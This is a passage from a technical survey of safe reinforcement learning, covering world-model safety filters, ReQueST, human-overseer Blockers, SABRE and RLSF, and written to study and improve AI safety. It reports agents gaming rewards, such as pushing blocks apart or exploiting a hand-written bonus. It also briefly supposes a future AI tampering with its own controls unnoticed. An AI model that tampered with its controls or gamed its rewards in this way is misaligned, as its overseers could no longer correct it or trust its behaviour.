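Kim and colleagues found that the robot did not need the infrared camera after training. They trained a world model to predict both the colour and the infrared images from colour images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, probably because the model had learned from the infrared data that lifting prevents overheating. The filter still could not determine how hot the wax was, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

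In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can detect spilled rice but cannot show beforehand whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

Kim and colleagues then calibrated both filters to miss about 12 percent of spills. This required the camera-only filter to block any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2 percent or more, compared with 24 percent for the filter with touch. After calibration, the two filters were equally safe. With a full bottle, each let the rice spill in 7 of 50 trials. But the camera-only filter also blocked most harmless movements. With an empty bottle, where nothing could spill, it allowed the pouring motion in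 only 9 of 50 trials, compared with 30 for the filter with touch.

### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong because a person was careless or because the labelling rule overlooked something. Mootz and colleagues' first rule counted contacts while the ball was braking but not contacts during the push. They corrected the rule after training their detectors and used the corrected labels for the evaluation. The calibrated filters still missed only about 2 percent of hazards.

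Errors in the calibration labels are more dangerous than errors in the training labels. Training label errors make the detector worse at separating safe states from unsafe ones, but if the calibration labels are correct, the threshold still limits misses and the detector raises more false alarms instead. If the calibration labels are wrong, the threshold limits misses of the states labelled unsafe, which may not be the states that are unsafe. A test set with the same errors would not reveal the problem. The calibration and test sets are usually much smaller than the training set, so two people can label them independently and settle their disagreements. In the training set, developers can first check the examples where the detector's score differs most from the label.

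### Unfamiliar states and a wrong world model

Distribution shift can affect a latent safety filter's world model as well as its failure detector. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions treats the zone as harmless.

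Gaps in the recorded actions can have the opposite effect. When Nakamura and colleagues left all right turns out of the training data, their filter raised false alarms wherever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree where there was plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement u measures how unfamiliar a step is. The filter then replaces the failure score with

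min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The score becomes negative if the detector recognises a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Seo and colleagues set ε on held-out recordings, so that familiar runs seldom exceed it.

They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
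|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar states count as unsafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same idea, trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |

The last row shows that detecting unfamiliarity was not a substitute for labelled failures. The threshold also matters. In a test with a simulated car, the calibrated threshold gave 5 percent misses and 7 percent false alarms. Raising it by 0.3 increased misses to 57 percent, and lowering it by 0.3 increased false alarms to 15 percent.

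Networks with the same training data can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low and the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter measures the error directly. After each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted, ẑ, with the one that the encoder computes from the new image, z. The recent errors set a radius q around the next prediction, up to a fixed maximum, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that radius:

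V̄(ẑ) = min of V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

On the slippery patch, the error rose immediately and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also replayed failed runs of a real arm that was supposed to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When they delayed the camera images, their filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the other filters. However, the method is reactive, since the radius grows only after the model has made an error. Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe can prevent more failures. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in the simulated vase task, that approach had the fewest failures but often left the arm stalled.

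Even a good world model may not be able to predict a single outcome, because friction or weight can vary without showing in the images. An ordinary latent filter averages over the possible outcomes. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) tested such a filter on a simulated car. It missed 13 percent of the unsafe states when the steering reversed at random and 34 percent when random pushes moved the car. Seo and Bajcsy instead assume the worst outcome that is plausible under the world model, much as the drone's shield does with wind. This reduced the misses to 5 and 7 percent respectively, with false alarms at 4 and 2 percent. On a real robot arm, the same approach reduced failures from 44 to 13 percent.

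The result depends on a good definition of "plausible". Seo and Bajcsy exclude outcomes unlike anything in the training data. Without that restriction, the car's filter missed almost no unsafe states but raised false alarms on 38 percent of safe states when steering was reversed and 76 percent when the car was pushed randomly. They also tried both versions on a simulated arm that had to slide one block onto another. The arm succeeded in 44 percent of runs without a filter and in 73 percent with the restricted version. With the unrestricted version, it never succeeded. It failed in 43 percent of runs and neither succeeded nor failed in the rest.

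## Labelling imagined behaviour instead of real accidents

The robot arms that learned to avoid spills and falling blocks first had to cause many of both, so that people had failures to label. But a person can also label an imagined accident if a program can show what it would look like. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method based on this idea, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). The agent makes its mistakes inside a learned model of its environment, where a person judges them. It starts acting in the real environment only when that person is satisfied.

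### How ReQueST works

For the ledge robot, the procedure would be as follows.

1. People drive the robot around without letting it fall. A program trains a dynamics model on the recordings.
2. A program uses the dynamics model to generate short imagined runs, called hypothetical trajectories. In some of them the robot goes over the ledge.
3. A person watches these runs and gives each moment a reward, with a low one for falling.
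4. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's rewards.
5. The program uses the current reward model to find new trajectories worth asking about, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
6. The robot is now ready to drive. It imagines many sequences of actions, scores each with the reward model, carries out the start of the best one and then plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

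The labels need to mark only the fall, because the robot works out which actions lead to it when it plans. But it has to plan far enough ahead. At 4 m/s, a robot that plans half a second ahead doesn't predict the fall until it reaches the 8 m mark, 2 m past the boundary.

Random trajectories make poor questions, because most of them show nothing of interest. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

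J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how useful a label for the trajectory would be. p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the learned models of starting states and dynamics. Since these models are neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change to each action would alter the total, and it uses this to improve the trajectory step by step.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Reddy et al., 2019) describes the trajectories that four versions of its method produced in Car Racing, a video game in which a car has to stay on a road.

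| Kind of query | J is high when | Purpose | Result in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | several reward models disagree about the trajectory | get the most informative labels | the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| High reward | the predicted reward is high | expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours | the car followed the road and took a turn |
| Low reward | the predicted reward is low | add unsafe states to the data | the car left the road as fast as it could |
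| Novel | the trajectory is unlike earlier ones | cover a wide range of states | the car stood still |

The number λ sets the balance between informative and realistic queries. Suppose the program is choosing among three trajectories for the ledge robot, with made-up values for J and log p.

| Trajectory | J | log p | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leaps 5 m sideways off the floor | 8 | −20 | **8** | −2 | −92 |
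| Robot brakes late and falls | 5 | −4 | 5 | **3** | −15 |
| Robot drives as usual | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | **−4** |

With λ = 0, the program generates a query about an impossible leap, and with λ = 5, one about an ordinary drive, which teaches the reward model little. Only the middle value produces the query about late braking. Leike and Reddy report that the best λ differed between tasks, and that the usefulness of each kind of query also depended on how much data the reward model already had.

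The person's labels correct the reward model but not the dynamics model. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot stops in time, the person sees a safe stop and labels it safe. The term log p(τ) doesn't correct this error, because it comes from the same dynamics model.

### The first study

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labelled states by the task's true rewards. In the first task, an agent moved around a square with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. It started at the lower left in training and at the upper right in the test. An agent that learns by acting soon finds the goal from the training start and never encounters the trap. With ReQueST, the user can label states in and around the trap without the agent going there.

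ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states. According to Leike and Reddy, the other methods learned nothing about the trap. In the test they never reached the goal and crashed in 70 to 90 percent of runs. The ReQueST agent's crash rate fell to zero as the number of queries grew, although it reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 percent of test runs. In these tests the agent started in a different place than in training, and when the starting point was the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

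This task tested only part of the procedure. The researchers programmed the true dynamics by hand, each query was a single step long, and λ was 0. Only the Car Racing experiment used a learned dynamics model. There, ReQueST scored up to about 1,700 points, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

That dynamics model was learned from random driving. This is harmless in a game, but a real car that steers at random will soon hit something, so the method would cause the accidents it is supposed to prevent. Leike and Reddy answer that the model can also learn from safe demonstrations by experts.

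### Real people in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues tried this in 2022, replacing both the random driving and the simulated users with paid contractors. Their agent had a first-person view of a small 3D arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours moving the agent around. They were told to explore every part of the arena in as many ways as possible and never to fall. The dynamics model learned from about 15,000 of their runs, each up to 15 seconds long.

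Labelling took another 10 hours. Contractors watched imagined clips and drew a curve under each one, called a reward sketch, which rose as the agent approached an apple. The curve had to drop straight to its lowest value as soon as the agent got close to the edge. The contractors sketched 500 clips of random movement and then 200 clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward.

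For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement learning agent on the true rewards, with a penalty of 1 point for each fall. Larger penalties of 5 or 10 points kept it from learning the task, a problem Ray and colleagues had warned about. The agent fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case, and ended up eating all three apples. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls and produced an agent that ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its test runs.

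All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues hadn't tried very hard to prevent them, and they expect that incentives to be careful would bring the number close to zero. To check whether the method depended on these mistakes, they removed every run that contained a fall, trained a new dynamics model on the rest, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe as before.

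In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks set the standard agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent learned to push them as far apart as possible, which gave it a permanently high reward, and barely ate any apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its rewards came from the contractors' sketches. It still touched the blocks quite often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

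Several details make the result less general than it looks.

- **Simple labels did not work.** When the contractors' sketches gave way to the three labels of the first study ("good", "unsafe" and "neutral"), the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from.
- **Part of the reward was hand-written.** An agent that followed the sketches alone would walk up to an apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away.
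- **Planning was slow.** With 50 machines working in parallel, 15 seconds of play took 15 minutes.
- **The researchers used the real arena for tuning.** They chose the reward model's settings by how well the finished agent performed there, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this where accidents matter.

The main bottleneck was the dynamics model. Apples appeared and disappeared in its predictions, and long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. More labels would not have solved this, because performance stopped improving after about 250 sketches.

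### Letting a person stage the accidents

A person who knows the task can also produce informative trajectories by playing in the learned simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) did this in Car Racing with the DROPJ method. The user drove ten imagined episodes of about 30 seconds each and deliberately left the road in some of them.

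When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the same game, the program needed more than three minutes to generate each 50-step trajectory. The person would have waited about four hours for the 75 trajectories behind ReQueST's best model, compared with five minutes of playing. The played trajectories were also more varied. They led to higher scores too, but with ten test runs per method, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

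DROPJ also changes the labels. The user watches two clips and says whether each is safe. Only if both are safe does the user say which is better. The reward model converts the total predicted rewards of the clips, R₁ and R₂, into a probability that the user prefers the first:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training moves P towards a target. The target is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.5 if the two are equally good or both unsafe. P reaches 0.75 when R₁ exceeds R₂ by about 1.1. P never reaches 1, so when only one clip is safe, training keeps lowering the reward of the unsafe one. This gives safety priority over speed. However, the method treats two unsafe clips as equally bad, even if one shows a wheel on the kerb and the other a car lost in the grass.

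With 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car left the road significantly less often than one trained on preferences without the safety questions. It slowed down in turns and covered less distance. A standard agent with access to the true rewards scored higher, but it spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

Kazantzidis and colleagues count zero unsafe states in training for DROPJ because all the labelled driving was imagined by a world model. But the world model had learned from 600 recorded drives, some with deliberate mistakes, and the count leaves out the accidents in those drives.

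### Can people explore safely?

Labelling imagined behaviour works only if somebody can first record the environment without serious accidents. Twenty untrained contractors could do this in an arena with apples, but Rahtz and colleagues accept that untrained people couldn't do it everywhere. Only a few experts can fly a helicopter safely, and they would have to demonstrate aerobatics as well, because little can be learned from ordinary flights about how the helicopter behaves in those manoeuvres.

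They reply that the recordings can come from people doing their usual work, which adds no new accidents. The demonstrations don't have to be good, because ReQueST uses them only to learn what actions do, while a method that copies a demonstrator is limited by that person's skill. But ReQueST needs more recordings than such a method, because they have to cover the whole range of states that matter.

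### Is there a safe state close to the danger?

The ledge robot can drive up to the edge and stop, so safe recordings can show what danger looks like from nearby. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, but a moment later it is too late to prevent the cup from breaking.

They reply that one could record minor accidents, such as dropping plastic cups, and hope that the dynamics model generalises to porcelain. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest the same, and add that a vehicle could roll gently into foam barriers. They also reply that an agent may not need to know about the drop if it stays close to behaviour that people have rewarded, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. Rahtz and colleagues point out that this second approach fails when the hazard lies on the way to the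 goal, as the red blocks did.

Newer evidence from robot arms suggests that the first reply is necessary but not sufficient. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran the altered versions to see which failed. They then used world models to predict the outcomes. In a cup-moving task on a real arm, a model trained only on successes generated success-like videos for 90 percent of the failed actions, so a person labelling those videos would have approved almost all of them.

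After the model had also trained on executed failures, the share fell to 33 percent. But failures from one group of simulated tasks helped only partly with others. Xu and colleagues measured how often a model gives a successful action a higher value than a failed one, where 50 percent is chance. This rose from about 50 to 74 percent in the tasks that supplied the failures. It rose to 63 and 59 percent in two other groups and stayed at chance in a fourth. A developer who collects failures with plastic cups would therefore have to check that the model also judges actions better with porcelain ones.

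These results seem to conflict with the finding that Rahtz and colleagues could leave out every fall. They could probably do so because the edge of the arena was visible and the contractors gave the lowest reward to any clip in which the agent came near it. The dynamics model only had to predict approaches to the edge, not falls. An insufficient grip may give no such visible warning. Even a visible hazard can cause problems if it is missing from the recordings, as the forbidden zone was for Seo and colleagues' simulated car.

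Planning can make such errors worse. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that searching for the best predicted outcome can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

### Can people recognise the danger?

Rahtz and colleagues think that people can recognise the hazards in tasks of current practical interest, but not necessarily those that future AI systems will create. For example, a system might tamper with its own controls in a way that is harmful because no one would notice. They say ReQueST would then need other methods that help people judge behaviour too complex for them to assess alone.

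People can also miss ordinary physical hazards. *SafeStage* (2026), a test of safety in robot manipulation, compared automatic safety checks with human judgements on 240 simulated runs. The checks flagged 98.8 percent of the runs that people judged unsafe, and people agreed with 95.8 percent of the flags. But *SafeStage* does not treat the human labels as ground truth, because brief contacts and small violations of the required distance are hard to see on video.

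Imagined videos can also be hard to label. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to give a neutral reward when a clip became too blurred to follow, so a hazard hidden by the blur would count as harmless. Kazantzidis and colleagues let users skip unclear questions. Two people answered the same 600 questions, and both skipped 172 of them, sometimes because the world model had made up objects. They disagreed on only 2 percent of the questions that involved an unsafe clip and that both answered.

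The cases they found debatable were often close to the boundary, such as a car that veered slightly towards the grass and corrected itself. The second person mostly labelled these as safe, while the first had labelled them unsafe or skipped them. The car trained on the second person's labels still stayed off the grass in the tests, but it drove closer to the edge of the road. When Kazantzidis and colleagues falsified labels, DROPJ tolerated errors in 60 percent of the questions where both clips were safe. On questions that involved an unsafe clip, it partly tolerated a 10 percent error rate and broke down above 15 percent.

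### From games to robots and cars

The complete loop, in which people label imagined accidents and an agent trained on those labels then acts, still seems to run only in games. Kazantzidis and colleagues name a laboratory robot as a next step, but researchers have already applied parts of the loop to real robots and to driving.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge imagined runs of a real two-armed robot. They adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what the robot's four cameras would show after each movement, and used an image editor to add hazards to the starting scene. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The robot behaved the same way when the researchers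 rebuilt the scenes with props. The videos lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. The researchers used people's judgements to find faults in a finished policy rather than to train a reward model.

Human ratings can also train an automatic judge. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, describes the GigaWorld-1 project, in which people rated generated robot videos on a four-level scale. A model that accepts images and text then learned to imitate these ratings, so that it could rate far more videos than people could watch. The scale combined the robot's success with the realism of the video, so a low rating alone does not show whether the robot failed or the video was unrealistic.

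The search for informative trajectories has a close modern counterpart that needs no human labels. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, use world models that turn random noise into video, so that different noise produces different outcomes of the same action. Their program adjusts the noise to maximise

log p(yes) − log p(no) + plausibility

The probabilities come from a model that takes the video and a description of an event, such as coffee beans spilling, and outputs whether the event occurs. The plausibility term keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise produces unrealistic videos. It serves the same purpose as λ log p(τ) in ReQueST. But ReQueST searches for actions worth asking about, while StressDream keeps the action fixed and searches for a plausible bad outcome of that action.

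A bag dropped from high above a table may or may not spill, and a single imagined run may show only the lucky outcome. StressDream searches the world model for bad outcomes. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, it raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54 to 94 percent. Choosing actions that avoided those outcomes raised a robot policy's success rate from 39 to 71 percent. The search can't find an accident to which the world model assigns no probability.

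Developers don't need human judgement to label collisions when a conventional simulator can register them. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a learned world model and uses a network to predict how unsafe each imagined step is. The network learned from contacts recorded automatically in simulated runs. Automatic labelling is consistent and takes little effort, but it covers only hazards that a program can measure.

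A model can also imagine only a limited time ahead. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a detector that judges a proposed robot action from an imagined view of its result. Using the imagined view raised the detector's balanced accuracy from 75.6 to 81.0 percent on one test set and from 72.1 to 77.4 percent on another. But on recordings from a real robot, the imagined images became blurred after about 0.3 seconds. At 4 m/s, the ledge robot travels only 1.2 m in that time but needs 4 m to stop.

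Similar methods exist for language-model agents, which act by writing text or using websites. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to summarise what happened after each step in about 4,000 recorded runs. A second model learned to predict these summaries, so it could describe an action's likely consequences before the agent took it. The recordings included failed runs because these show what happens after a poor action. The summaries concern mistakes that keep an agent from finishing its task, not actions that cause harm.

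## Learning from an overseer who watches and intervenes

An overseer who watches the real agent can see hazards, such as a ledge, that a world model may be unable to show to a person labelling imagined videos. The overseer only has to decide whether the agent's next action is acceptable, but must be present while the agent learns and object in time to stop a dangerous action.

### How a person's decisions become a detector

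Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built a training procedure around such an overseer.

1. The agent observes the state s and proposes an action a, which goes to the person first.
2. If the action is acceptable, the person lets it through and the agent receives the usual reward.
3. If the action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
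4. A program stores every pair of s and a with the person's decision.
5. A neural network called the Blocker learns to predict these decisions.
6. Once the Blocker does well on decisions kept out of its training, the person leaves and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

The Blocker is a detector that also acts as a safety filter. To avoid missing unsafe actions, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that it blocks far too many actions, then raising it until the agent can learn its task. When the Blocker rejects an action, it either substitutes a safe one that the person has named or makes the agent choose again.

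Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016) tried an early form of this idea in a racing game. In *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, they trained a network on a human instructor's labels to classify the car's situation as safe or unsafe. When the situation was unsafe, a pretrained safe policy drove until the danger had passed. This significantly reduced accidents, mostly early in training.

### Three Atari games

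Saunders and colleagues tested their scheme on three video games. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | over 10,000 catastrophes | none |
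| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | over 10,000 catastrophes | none |
| Road Runner | losing a life on the first level | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The blocking did not keep the agents from learning to play. In Pong, the Blocker also worked for agents it had not trained with. One of these had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, but the Blocker still stopped every attempt.

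In Road Runner, catastrophes were more varied. A death rate of 0.0001 per frame still means about 100 deaths in a million frames, though that is far fewer than the 5,000 without oversight. The first version of the detector did much worse because it failed on situations missing from its data. Held-out decisions give little warning of such failures, because they come from the same hours of play as the training data. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the detector's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of its earlier level.

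### An agent that forgets what is dangerous

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but were free to carry out the catastrophic action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they continued to cause them in all three games.

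The Pong agent might have attempted catastrophes by chance, because it chose its actions at random, with higher probabilities for better ones. Or it might have forgotten what it had learned. To find out, Saunders and colleagues switched off the randomness, the learning or both in an agent protected by the Blocker, and counted the catastrophes it attempted per episode.

| How the agent chose actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
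|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten.

An agent that avoids a hazard stops collecting examples of it. As its network adjusts to other parts of the game, it loses what it learned about the hazard, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent then needs another accident to relearn the danger. A Blocker whose training has ended doesn't forget in this way, so Saunders and colleagues never switch it off.

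A developer can also keep training the agent on old examples. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) stored dangerous experiences separately from safe ones so that training would keep drawing on both. They credit this with a large drop in accidents, even in tasks where the blocking mostly failed. A standard agent without the separate storage kept having accidents after its performance had levelled off.

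### What the watching costs

The person has to watch until the Blocker has enough examples. If the person needs t seconds per observation, and the training set has N_all observations, the total time is

C = t × N_all

Most observations are safe and contribute little. Let N be the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs, and ρ the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophic one. Then N_all = ρ × N, so

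C = t × ρ × N

For Pong, Saunders and colleagues measured t, ρ and N. They also considered an agent that had already learned elsewhere to avoid the forbidden zone.

| Agent | t | ρ | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the game | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
| Already avoids the hazard | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | 111 days |

Teaching the Blocker to keep the paddle away from the bottom of the screen would take 111 days of watching around the clock, or 333 days at eight hours a day. A careful agent takes a lot of human time to oversee because it hardly ever proposes anything that needs blocking. The second value of ρ is realistic, since the original agent reached it after about 200,000 frames.

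Hazards that appear late in a task also take up a lot of the overseer's time. In all three games, the catastrophes could happen right at the start. But in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching those frames would take at least a year. At 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

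### Fewer hours for the same detector

The time per observation, t, cannot fall much below 0.1 seconds, so large savings have to come from ρ and N.

One way to lower ρ is to place the agent near hazards more often. Xu, Liu and colleagues sometimes started their simulated robots next to an obstacle. They also withheld the environment's penalty for hitting it during this phase, so that the robots would not learn to stay away too soon. The oversight took about 3 hours for the simpler tasks and 5 hours for a four-legged robot, at about 0.1 seconds per label. If this method lowered ρ in Pong from 166 to 10, the 4.4 hours would fall to 16 minutes. But with a real robot, the overseer could miss a hazard on any of these attempts.

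A second way is to use an agent that learns from less experience. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had their agent learn a dynamics model and plan with it. A person blocked unsafe actions for at most 1,000 steps before a detector took over. The table gives the number of catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds, one with a fire to avoid and one with water.

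| Training | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with detector | 54 | 157 |
| Agent with dynamics model | 49 | 100 |
| Agent with dynamics model and detector | 7 | 22 |

In the water task, the planning agent also produced better training data. After 1,000 steps, a detector trained on its behaviour was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for one trained on the ordinary agent's behaviour. The better detector caught every unsafe action in its test set, yet the agent still ended up in the water 22 times. The test set probably lacked some of the situations the agent later met.

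Reusing a detector also spreads its cost over several agents, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong.

### Asking only when unsure

An overseer has little to do while the ledge robot is far from the ledge. Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the overseer take breaks then, but pointed out that the rule for calling them back must never miss a new hazard, because nobody else is watching.

Many methods request help when the agent is uncertain, but this can miss cases where help is needed or trigger unnecessary requests. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) give an example from a driving simulator in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. When the car in front suddenly turned right, a person saw the need to step in, but the uncertainty measure did not trigger a request. Later, it triggered one on a bend that the agent was handling well.

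Cai and colleagues instead train a network to predict when a person would intervene. The network is trained to output −1 for the person's actions and +1 for agent actions that clearly differ from them. The agent asks for help when the predicted score exceeds a threshold, so it asks less often as its driving becomes more like the person's. They report a 40 percent improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over ThriftyDAgger, a method based on uncertainty. A person still has to supervise some complete runs at the start, and the rule is not guaranteed to catch every danger.

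*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm with a safety guarantee. Between runs, a person answers questions about whether a certain action is safe in a certain state, rather than watching the agent act. The developer supplies a set of candidate safety rules, and SABRE discards every rule that contradicts an answer. The agent takes only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe. If there is no such action, it follows a fallback policy known to be safe, such as standing still.

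Suppose the ledge robot travels at 4 m/s and decides at every metre whether to roll on or brake. The candidate rules all have the form "rolling on is unsafe from x metres onwards", and under all of them it is safe up to the 2 m mark. The robot rolls to 3 m, where the rules differ, and brakes. After the run, a person says that rolling on would have been safe, so on the next run the robot goes to 4 m. Eventually it brakes at 6 m and the person says that rolling on from there would have been unsafe, so the robot has learned where the boundary is without crossing it.

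SABRE first rewards the agent for reaching states where the rules disagree, rather than waiting for it to come across them, and only later looks for the safe policy that earns the most in the actual task. Bennett and colleagues proved that the agent never takes an unsafe action, even in training, and that with high probability its final policy comes within a chosen margin ε of the best safe one. For runs of H steps, the number of labels grows roughly as H² · log(1/ε), while the number of runs grows at least as fast as H⁴/ε. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes at least ten times as many runs but only about twice as many labels.

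In a small test with five steps per run, a program took the person's role. SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 percent of the state-action pairs that the agent encountered over 7,000 runs. The agent took no unsafe actions and eventually reached a near-optimal reward. A standard algorithm reached about the same reward but took many unsafe actions.

The guarantee requires that the true rule is among the candidates, that the fallback is always safe and that every answer is correct. Suppose the ledge robot's candidate rules leave out speed. A person says, correctly, that rolling on from 8 m is safe at 2 m/s. SABRE then also allows the robot to roll on from 8 m at 4 m/s, and it goes over the edge. Bennett and colleagues call the dependence on these assumptions a major limitation. The mentor-query theorems described earlier also depend on a known class of possible rules.

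### Judging whole runs afterwards

It takes even less work to watch a recorded run and give a single verdict on it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, designed a method for this, called RLSF. A person marks a run, or a segment of one, as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Every state in it then gets the same label, and a classifier learns to estimate

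p_safe = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

Here d_g is how often a state occurs in segments marked safe, and d_b is how often it occurs in segments marked unsafe. The method treats a state as unsafe if p_safe is below 0.5.

Suppose 100 runs of the ledge robot pass the 3 m mark at 4 m/s, and 40 of them end in a fall. The 3 m mark gets a p_safe of 0.6, so it counts as safe. Every run that passes the 8 m mark at that speed ends in a fall, so that mark gets 0 and counts as unsafe, although the robot has not yet fallen there. Verdicts on whole runs can therefore reveal the boundary, whereas labels that mark only the fall do not. But if 60 of the 100 runs had ended in a fall, the 3 m mark would get 0.4 and be wrongly counted as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues proved that, with enough correct feedback, the method makes only this kind of error.

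To save further work, RLSF shows the person only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and did better than other ways of choosing runs, which used 2,000. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the agent came within about 80 percent of the performance of an algorithm given the true costs. What it learned about hazards with one simulated robot could also be used to train a robot with a different body, without new feedback. However, a program gave all the feedback in these experiments, and Chirra and colleagues note that people would make more mistakes.

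The main drawback is that nobody stops the agent before it does harm, so the method suits simulators and tasks where accidents do little damage. It also saves the least work when the agent is most dangerous. In a driving simulator, an untrained agent drove so recklessly that almost any longer segment would have contained a violation, so Chirra and colleagues had to go back to labelling single states.

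### When people step in on robots and cars

A detector trained on interventions is limited by how well the overseer times them. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. The robot's proposed actions were about as good when people took over as at other times. People intervened after the robot had made no progress for a while, and their corrections were often worse than what a well-trained policy would have done.

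These overseers were reacting to stalled tasks, not to hazards. If people react to danger in the same way, the action they block is often not the one that caused the trouble, and the label comes too late. The study also casts doubt on tests with simulated overseers, which usually intervene when a single action is bad. When Teegavarapu and colleagues used a simulated overseer that intervenes when progress stalls, six learning algorithms ranked in the same order as they did with real people.

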